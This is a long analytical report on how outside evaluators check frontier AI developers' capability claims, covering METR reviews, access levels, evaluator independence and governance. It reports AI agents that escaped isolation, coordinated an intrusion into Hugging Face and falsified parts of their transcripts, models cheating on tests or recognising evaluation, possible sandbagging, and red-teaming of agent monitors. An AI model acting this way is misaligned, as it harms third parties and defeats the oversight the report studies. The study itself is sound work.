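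He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood under its policy. But Anthropic first answered in the documents for its planned share sale, which Zinner compared version by version. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that such late recognition had happened before, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

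On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. The two statements are compatible because only the first was limited to a single model.

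The dates don't strongly support the conclusion that METR forced Anthropic to change its mind. Anthropic warned of an imminent crossing three days before METR published, though METR had been working with Anthropic's staff for weeks and may have influenced them privately. Investors' right to sue over omitted risks also gave Anthropic a reason for disclosure that it hadn't had in August. McCandlish said that Anthropic had arranged the assessment earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, which suggests that at least some people there wanted to know what it would find.

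The new determination is harder to check than the old one. METR could compare the August claim with existing scores, but a claim about future models depends on forecasts, which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic also hasn't named the models or said how much acceleration it expects from them. By 12 November, Zinner had found no announcement of the decision outside the filing. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and that further reports would follow.

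OpenAI has published data on its own progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The data show one measure of prediction error falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in 2022 to 2025. METR responded on 24 November by discussing how to interpret the figures and what further data would help. Prediction error falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that useful abilities are growing seven times as fast, and if a developer publishes such numbers without context, readers have to guess how the two are related.

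### Agreement, and how much it proves

Most other outside work has been less contentious. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, in which the company's deployed models would act against its intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and one by METR. METR's evaluators read drafts with and without redactions and agreed with the assessment, as they write in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

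METR's agreement is more valuable because METR read the unredacted draft and could see what Anthropic had chosen to withhold. But its review still started from an argument Anthropic had written, and a reviewer can more easily notice weak steps in an argument than notice that the writer never collected some of the evidence. If Anthropic's data contained an error that the text didn't reveal, both organizations would probably have reached the same wrong answer.

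*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026. The three METR researchers who wrote it lacked the wider access their colleagues had for the study of acceleration, so it deserves less weight than the November documents. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the researchers say its feedback led to only small changes and no new conclusions.

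METR relied on OpenAI in a different way when it tested the company's models. Before GPT-5 was released in 2025, METR used AI to examine the model's written reasoning and judged it unlikely that the model was deliberately underperforming. METR also found many cases of cheating. Its confidence that the results weren't misleading depended partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An outside evaluator can run its own tests but still need the developer to explain whether anything in the model's training would distort the results. Later that year, METR also assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025).

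METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing its gpt-oss models. OpenAI planned to let anyone download the models and couldn't withdraw them later, so as a test it first trained them to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that they stayed below its High threshold. METR recommended changes to the experiments and later published an account, which it lists under October 2025, of how OpenAI had followed up. This kind of review can improve a test before anyone relies on it, but it doesn't provide a second measurement, because OpenAI still did the training and recorded the scores.

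In early 2026, METR ran a joint trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The trial is more useful than a single company's review for comparing developers, though it could cover only those that agreed to take part.

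Outsiders have sometimes found problems that a company's own staff had missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. These exercises tested safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities, but the evidence is unusually clear, because whether an attack works doesn't depend on anyone's choice of baseline.

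Companies also find their own mistakes. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that one of the filters meant to stop help with chemical and biological weapons had gone eleven months with an unnoticed gap. It revised its earlier rating of that risk for the worse, ai.rud.is reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger at thezvi gave the company credit for revealing a lot that it didn't have to, assuming it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. The disclosure is a point in favour of Anthropic's candour, but it also means that the company's earlier assessment was too optimistic for a reason unrelated to any evaluator's ties.

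These cases cannot be used to estimate how often developers' assessments are biased, because the developers chose which models and documents to open to reviewers, and a company that expected a damaging review could have declined one. METR also did most of the reviewing, so a mistake in its usual methods could affect many of the comparisons.

### Government tests of cyber ability

Cybersecurity allows a somewhat better comparison, because governments run their own tests. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute didn't try to reproduce that count. Its evidence comes from two simulated attacks, and the newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both.

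Mythos outperformed every model the institute had tested before on these simulations. If Anthropic had exaggerated the model's hacking ability for publicity, the institute should have found it weaker than the company described. But finding a flaw in a piece of software and working through a long attack on a network are different skills, so the institute's result supports the claim that Mythos is unusually capable without confirming the number of flaws.

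Outsiders can check that number, which they can't do for most capability claims. Software maintainers can confirm that a reported flaw exists, whatever the company's motives for reporting it. The word "serious" leaves more room for judgement, as does the number of false reports that somebody had to discard. A model that finds 5,000 real flaws in 6,000 reports is far more useful to an attacker than one that finds the same 5,000 in a million reports.

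A developer's assessment and an outside review can also seem to disagree because they cover different versions of a model. If the institute had published a result for the older version of Mythos Preview while Anthropic described the newer one, Anthropic would have seemed to exaggerate, although both reports would have been accurate. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 can't be compared with a British pre-release result, because Anthropic didn't give the institute the model in time.

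Even if an outside review matched a developer's result, that wouldn't show that the developer had applied its threshold correctly. A government team can report that a model completed 32 steps of a simulated attack, but someone still has to judge whether a real target would be as easy. A simulation without defenders who detect and respond to the intrusion would provide little evidence about how the model would perform against a well-guarded company.

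### The 2025 tests between rivals

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used its own tests and relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's testing.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved well on most of the tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. Refusing kept their errors low, but they often gave no answer when a correct one would have been useful.

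Unlike a friendly reviewer, each company gains when its rival's model looks bad, so the exercise resembles the opposed advocates of economic theory more than most outside reviews do. But each company also knew that the other was about to publish too, and might have softened its criticism in the hope of similar treatment. Each had also developed its tests while working on its own models, and may have already trained away from those models the faults its tests were best at finding.

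These tests mostly measured behaviour, such as whether a model would refuse requests, flatter the user or make things up, and only incidentally measured what it could do. GPT-4o might comply with a request about a weapon but give useless instructions, and Claude might refuse the same request despite being able to answer it. A cross-test of dangerous capabilities would require each company to give its competitor a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests, along with enough computing power and time to find out how much the model could do.

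## What can a developer do to make its own evaluators more independent?

A developer's own employees still produce most of the estimates that release decisions depend on. The developer can limit how much its managers influence what these employees test, find and report, though the employees will still be insiders.

### The case for testing in-house

Defenders of in-house evaluation argue first that employees have more access to models than outsiders do. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical-level model while it is still in development, so somebody has to test unfinished versions. Employees can do this throughout training, while METR, an outside evaluator, had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5.

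Employees also know the model better than outsiders do. They can find out whether its training data included the answers to a test, and they can ask the engineer who built a tool why it failed. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse dangerous requests, and it uses the best supporting software available. Outside evaluators have to negotiate for each of these kinds of access.

Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk, because each of them could leak information. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's vice presidents wanted to ensure that outsiders couldn't see the company's intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

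In-house teams are also fast. OpenAI's staff ran the tests behind the August announcement about Astra in a few days, and reached their conclusion the night before the company published it in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). An outside organisation could have matched that speed only if it had already been working inside the company.

These are good reasons for employees to run the tests, but much weaker reasons for managers to choose the thresholds, decide when testing stops and write the public account. A developer could also give embedded evaluators the same access, which weakens the argument further.

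### Safeguards and their weak points

Pre-registration stops a team from moving a threshold after it has seen the score. OpenAI already does part of this. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that staff choose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a capability level. But its April 2025 framework sets no minimum for attempts or computing power.

The rule for following up the first test can also introduce bias. If the automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's reviewers may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing more. If the scores are higher, the reviewers can accept them or ask for slower research. Suppose each stage gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, independently of the other, and the second stage's answer is final whenever that stage takes place.

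| Rule | Dangerous model missed | Harmless model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test only | 20% | 20% |
| Recheck high scores | 36% | 4% |
| Recheck low scores | 4% | 36% |

A company that rechecks only unwelcome results will therefore miss dangerous models more often, even if it runs every test honestly. OpenAI's practice is less one-sided than the case in the second row. Its reviewers may also order deeper research when a model seems close to Critical, and the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence. But these steps are optional. A fixed rule to recheck every score within a set distance above or below the threshold would be safer.

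A developer can have a second team repeat the analysis without knowing what the first one concluded. The logs are enough for that team to catch miscounted answers, but to catch weak testing it also needs the model and its own computing budget. In a related approach described in Google DeepMind's reports on its Gemini models, staff outside the development team run some of the safety tests without showing the developers the prompts. Keeping the prompts hidden makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests, although both teams work for the same company.

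A developer can have its evaluators report to someone outside product management, which protects them from the person whose launch they might delay. Boeing's authorised employees lacked such a reporting line. The weakness of this arrangement is that the chief executive can change it.

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical work on its preparedness framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The following August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The newspaper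 and the company agree on most of the arrangement but disagree about what to call it. The name matters less for independence than whether somebody outside the product teams sees all the evidence and can take it to the board.

An internal auditor would check whether staff ran every planned test, kept to the thresholds they had registered and logged every attempt. A board committee should hire the auditor and be the only body that can dismiss them. The audit would catch skipped steps and unannounced changes, but an auditor without technical skill can't tell whether the evaluators tried hard enough.

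Pay is harder to fix. Suppose an evaluator earns $400,000 a year in cash and holds $4 million in company shares. If an alarming report delays a launch and cuts the share price by 5%, the evaluator loses $200,000, half a year's cash pay. The developer could pay its evaluators entirely in cash, or let them sell their shares at a price agreed before testing starts. It could also avoid tying their bonuses to launch dates. OpenAI's framework includes none of these measures. They would be expensive while share prices are rising, because evaluators would give up gains that their colleagues keep, and the best might move to other teams. Applying the measures only to the few people who sign the capability report would cost less.

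Publishing dissent makes it harder for a manager to present a divided team as confident. A system card could state how many evaluators disagreed with a threshold decision, and why. In a team of six, though, colleagues will know who dissented even if the card leaves out the name.

Outsiders can redo a developer's calculation if they have the raw results, such as the score and number of attempts for each task. METR derived its factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures in much the same way. Developers have reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, as well as the test questions, which may otherwise end up in a later model's training data. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise results to protect safety or its intellectual property.

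### Who reviews and who decides

OpenAI's evaluators compile their results in a capabilities report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation, so the group can't "filibuster".

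The company's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A member who opposes a launch may therefore need the same executives to reappoint them within a year. Having the board make the appointments, for longer terms that can't be renewed, would reduce this pressure.

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, that oversees major releases, according to OpenAI (2025). The committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI said at the time that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model and would receive regular technical reports on later models. However, the committee sees mostly what management sends it. Usefully, any employee may also ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. A colleague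 who knows the evidence could then notice if the public account is too reassuring.

At Anthropic, in-house teams run the tests and write the risk reports, and a separate internal team has reviewed some of the company's safety arguments. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the authority to approve outside reviewers and to request an external review of a risk report. It also gave the Trust a right to regular briefings. But the Trust has to learn that something is wrong before it can ask for a review, and it depends on management's briefings for much of what it knows.

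Some reviews are required without a request. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Trust to approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. It also requires an independent third party to review a report when two conditions are met. The model must be "highly capable", which GovAI considers a very high bar, and Anthropic must judge that it has significantly redacted the report. Both conditions leave room for judgement. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate sections on how to select outside reviewers and what access they get.

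Google DeepMind sets early-warning scores below its capability thresholds. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an early-warning score triggers a response plan, which internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve. Early warnings are a good way to prevent last-minute arguments about a threshold, because staff have to start planning before the model reaches it.

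| Developer | Reviews the evidence | Decides | Can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board and its safety committee |
| Anthropic | Internal reviewers, sometimes outsiders | Management, with approval from the board and Trust in some cases | Board and Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Internal councils approve the response plan | Google's management |

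### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated 12 companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them.

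Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 54%. Its largest gain over the median would be in governance, from 20% to 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

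These percentages measure written commitments, so a developer could score badly because its document is vague, even if its evaluators are careful, or score well with excellent rules that it ignores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their scoring is partly subjective and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The low scores for audit are still informative, because a company that has an internal auditor can easily say so in writing.

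The 2025 ranking is a poor guide to the current documents, because both leading companies have since changed theirs. Anthropic's new powers for its Trust would probably raise its governance score, while its weaker commitment to pause would probably lower its score for reducing risk. Stelling and colleagues complained that without change logs, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to satisfy Californian and European law, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for any material update within 30 days.

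The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, publishes a broader AI Safety Index that also grades companies' practices. Its highest grade in July 2025 was a C+, which Anthropic received. The index uses 33 indicators across six areas, so it covers frameworks in less detail.

### Staff who disagree or talk to outsiders

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal design to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI said it hadn't approved Signal for this purpose, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

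OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported. In a longer statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, saying that they generally keep employment matters private.

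The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal to keep AI models' reasoning visible to humans. He says he had permission to discuss it and removed company secrets first.

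Wang, by contrast, says that OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email, access she had asked the company to remove almost a year earlier. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. All three deny having shared confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies having leaked any to the press.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about messaging, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because they had been pressing for outside oversight. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the evidence. Either way, an evaluator still at OpenAI can't tell from the public statements which conversations are safe to have. The three researchers warned in their letter to the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3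 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Korbak wants clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. When Anthropic admitted METR, it told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. A developer could also give written reasons for dismissing an evaluator and have a board committee review the evidence before the dismissal. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, but the company investigates the report itself.

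The law protects some of these disclosures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

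The Californian act doesn't protect disclosures to private evaluators such as METR. An in-house evaluator who tells METR that a test was too weak is therefore not protected under the act, although telling the attorney general the same thing might qualify for protection.

### Can executives undo the safeguards?

Sceptics argue that none of these safeguards is reliable, because the executives they restrain can change them. The revisions of 2025 and 2026 partly support this argument.

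In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability under its framework. It also added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it was relaxing them, keep them stronger than the rival's, and judge that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully. The Safety Advisory Group reviews any change to the framework, but the chief executive decides whether to make it.

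In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but a company can't expect outsiders to assume so when it changes a requirement about a week before having to meet it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, went further and dropped what many readers had taken as a promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments, but he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replied in the comments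 that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the old policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

Karnofsky also felt that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, which is plausible. If crossing a threshold no longer stops development, managers have less reason to want a model to score below it, so in-house evaluators may report more candidly. But their reports would also have less effect on the company's decisions.

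Astra tested the strictest rule in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it put its largest planned training run of one type on hold and paused many Astra-related projects until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. These measures were expensive, so the executives weren't simply discarding inconvenient rules.

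But the rewrite was still under way that month. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical, described the safeguards the company would use and still directed readers to the April 2025 framework. The people who wanted to resume work on Astra had also set the conditions for resuming it.

The sceptics are right about promises to stop, which Anthropic weakened and OpenAI interpreted for itself. They are less right about review and disclosure, which both companies strengthened in 2026, partly because new laws required it. A waiting period would make promises to stop harder to undo. A developer could weaken a threshold or safeguard only for models whose testing began after it published the change, and the board would have to approve any exception. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet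 the old one.

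## How much can outside evaluators see and publish when the developer controls access?

Executives can rewrite the rules that protect their own evaluators, which is a good reason to bring in outsiders, but outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) found that outside evaluators often could only prompt a model and read its answers, and usually had days rather than weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

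### What each level of access can show

Evaluators with no special access test the product after its release, as any customer could. If it carries out a dangerous task, they show that customers can misuse it. If it fails, they learn much less, because filters may have blocked an ability the model has. Limits on the number of requests may also leave them with too few attempts. An evaluator who sees no successes in 20 attempts can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below 14%. If 200 attempts all fail, the evaluator can say it is below 1.5%.

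With black-box access before release, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers but can't examine the model's internal workings. They can judge the model's abilities much better if the developer also supplies a version that rarely refuses, because that version's failures don't reflect the safeguards. METR (2026) had both such a version and the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning.

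A model's reasoning helps evaluators tell whether it can't do a task or won't. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't hiding its abilities. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised it was being evaluated, compared with none of the comparison runs. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

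With grey-box access, evaluators can see some of the values a model computes when it answers, such as the probability it gave to each possible next token. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the correct one-word answer to a question about a dangerous technique. An evaluator who asked 100 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but could read its probability directly with grey-box access. This method doesn't work for a long cyberattack, because a model could complete one in countless ways.

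White-box access also lets evaluators see all of the model's internals and train it further. They need this to judge what a thief could do with a stolen copy, because further training can bring back abilities that the developer taught the model not to use. In Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment, only the teams that could look inside the model found the goal.

Training data can also reveal whether a model had already seen the answers to a test. Documents and staff can help evaluators judge whether the developer reached its conclusion properly. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, Anthropic provided the unredacted text, an internal team's draft review, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. From these sources, evaluators can learn that staff disagreed or never ran an important test, which prompting the model wouldn't reveal. But if the developer's tests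 were weak, reading about them won't show what the model can do.

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels and match the levels to the European Union's code of practice for developers, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access for a significantly more capable model. They suggest white-box access with comprehensive information when a decision to deploy depends on the result. Decisions about capability thresholds often meet that condition, so by this standard most outside evaluators have too little access to support them.

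### How limited access distorts an estimate

When Britain's institute raised the budget for one simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the model's performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends reporting a score that is still rising with the budget as a lower bound.

Too little time usually lowers an estimate, but it can also raise one, because checking for cheating is slow. METR's runs of GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes that came from exploiting the tests. An evaluator whose deadline came before that review would have published the 13-hour figure.

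Evaluators may not know which tools a model works best with. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber tests when the software around it preserved the important parts of its earlier work during long tasks. An outsider whose software didn't do this would underestimate the model. OpenAI now gives evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. This should make results more accurate, but evaluators who rely only on the advice will miss whatever OpenAI's staff haven't thought of.

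Evaluators who lack access to one version of a model can't make up for it with more attempts on another, so it mattered that Britain's institute tested both versions of Claude Mythos Preview. Evaluators also need to keep their access to a model after a newer one replaces it, because otherwise nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.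 The investigation shows unusually well how an outsider's conclusions depend on access, although it concerned behaviour rather than capability.

OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The report therefore couldn't judge whether the safeguards were adequate, though a reader could easily take it for a verdict on the whole incident.

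The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site. They started with about 80 transcripts of agents' work and received about 200 more during the visit, along with a much larger set of messages late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back, and during the second visit they found signs that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30%. Before the third visit, it collected more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300 and the coverage to slightly over 90%.

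The early transcripts were also a skewed sample, because OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of intrusion. Suppose half of all agents had joined the attack, and the search was twice as likely to pick up those that had. Two thirds of the sample would then be attackers, however many transcripts OpenAI supplied. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This let the investigators work out which agents had written and read each message. They also discovered that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. They would have missed this if they had left after the planned two days.

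The investigators could read what the main model's agents had done, but they still couldn't run the model to test whether different instructions would change its behaviour. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse their training data after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The records were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on Sol. The investigators took no payment, but they relied on OpenAI for the records, for Sol and for about $400,000 of free computing credit to run it.

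OpenAI did far more than it had first promised. It shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. But an outside evaluator without legal powers still had to wait to be invited each time.

### The embedded work of 2026

The investigation was one of several arrangements that year in which outsiders worked inside a developer. METR's *Updates* lists its report on the earliest arrangement under March. The last four rows of the table cover the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November.

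| Evaluator | Staff | Duration | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 | 3 weeks | Some internal monitoring and security systems | Weaknesses in monitoring of agents | Private report; more findings published in May |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | 2 | 3 weeks | Code, documents, some technical staff | Weaknesses in monitoring of agents | Broad summary; evaluators couldn't disclose redactions |
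| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | 3 | 6 days | Transcripts, messages, interviews | Seven questions about the Hugging Face attack | Detailed report; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6 | Ongoing | Office, laptops, most systems used by risk staff | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
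| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Whether models could covertly resist their developer | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Not given | Not given | Model versions and records from one training run | Misbehaviour in that run; monitoring later, if agreed | Reports planned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not given | 6 weeks | Selected models, tests, results, approved staff | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |
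| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not given | Not given | Models' internal workings | Monitoring and correcting training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's staff; some findings public |

Reuters reported that after the summer's monitoring exercise, OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

Hardly any of this work measures dangerous capabilities directly. Most of it examines how models behave and whether the developer would notice misbehavior. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. SecureBio, its outside reviewer for biological and chemical weapons, has the narrowest, so it needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, and only METR has the broadest access. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio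 more access and publication rights after its current review. For now, Anthropic has the most control over what its outside evaluator can publish about one of the most serious harms.

### Who controls what evaluators publish?

In September, Amodei pledged to let embedded evaluators publish without editorial control, and days later OpenAI also promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Another source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced that it had given up any veto over METR's findings.

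Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve full texts. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

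Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but the companies' replies don't refute much of its account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some reports. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In the monitoring exercise that summer, METR and Redwood couldn't independently tell readers about redactions, so the normal practice OpenAI described had at least one recent exception.

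The companies' main worry was that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, since METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But an employee sitting beside the evaluators would discourage other staff from speaking frankly. Commercial secrets are also often evidence about risk, as they were when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research.

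The terms for redaction therefore matter more than a general promise of independence. At Anthropic, METR can't publish customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, but it can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, allows broader redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

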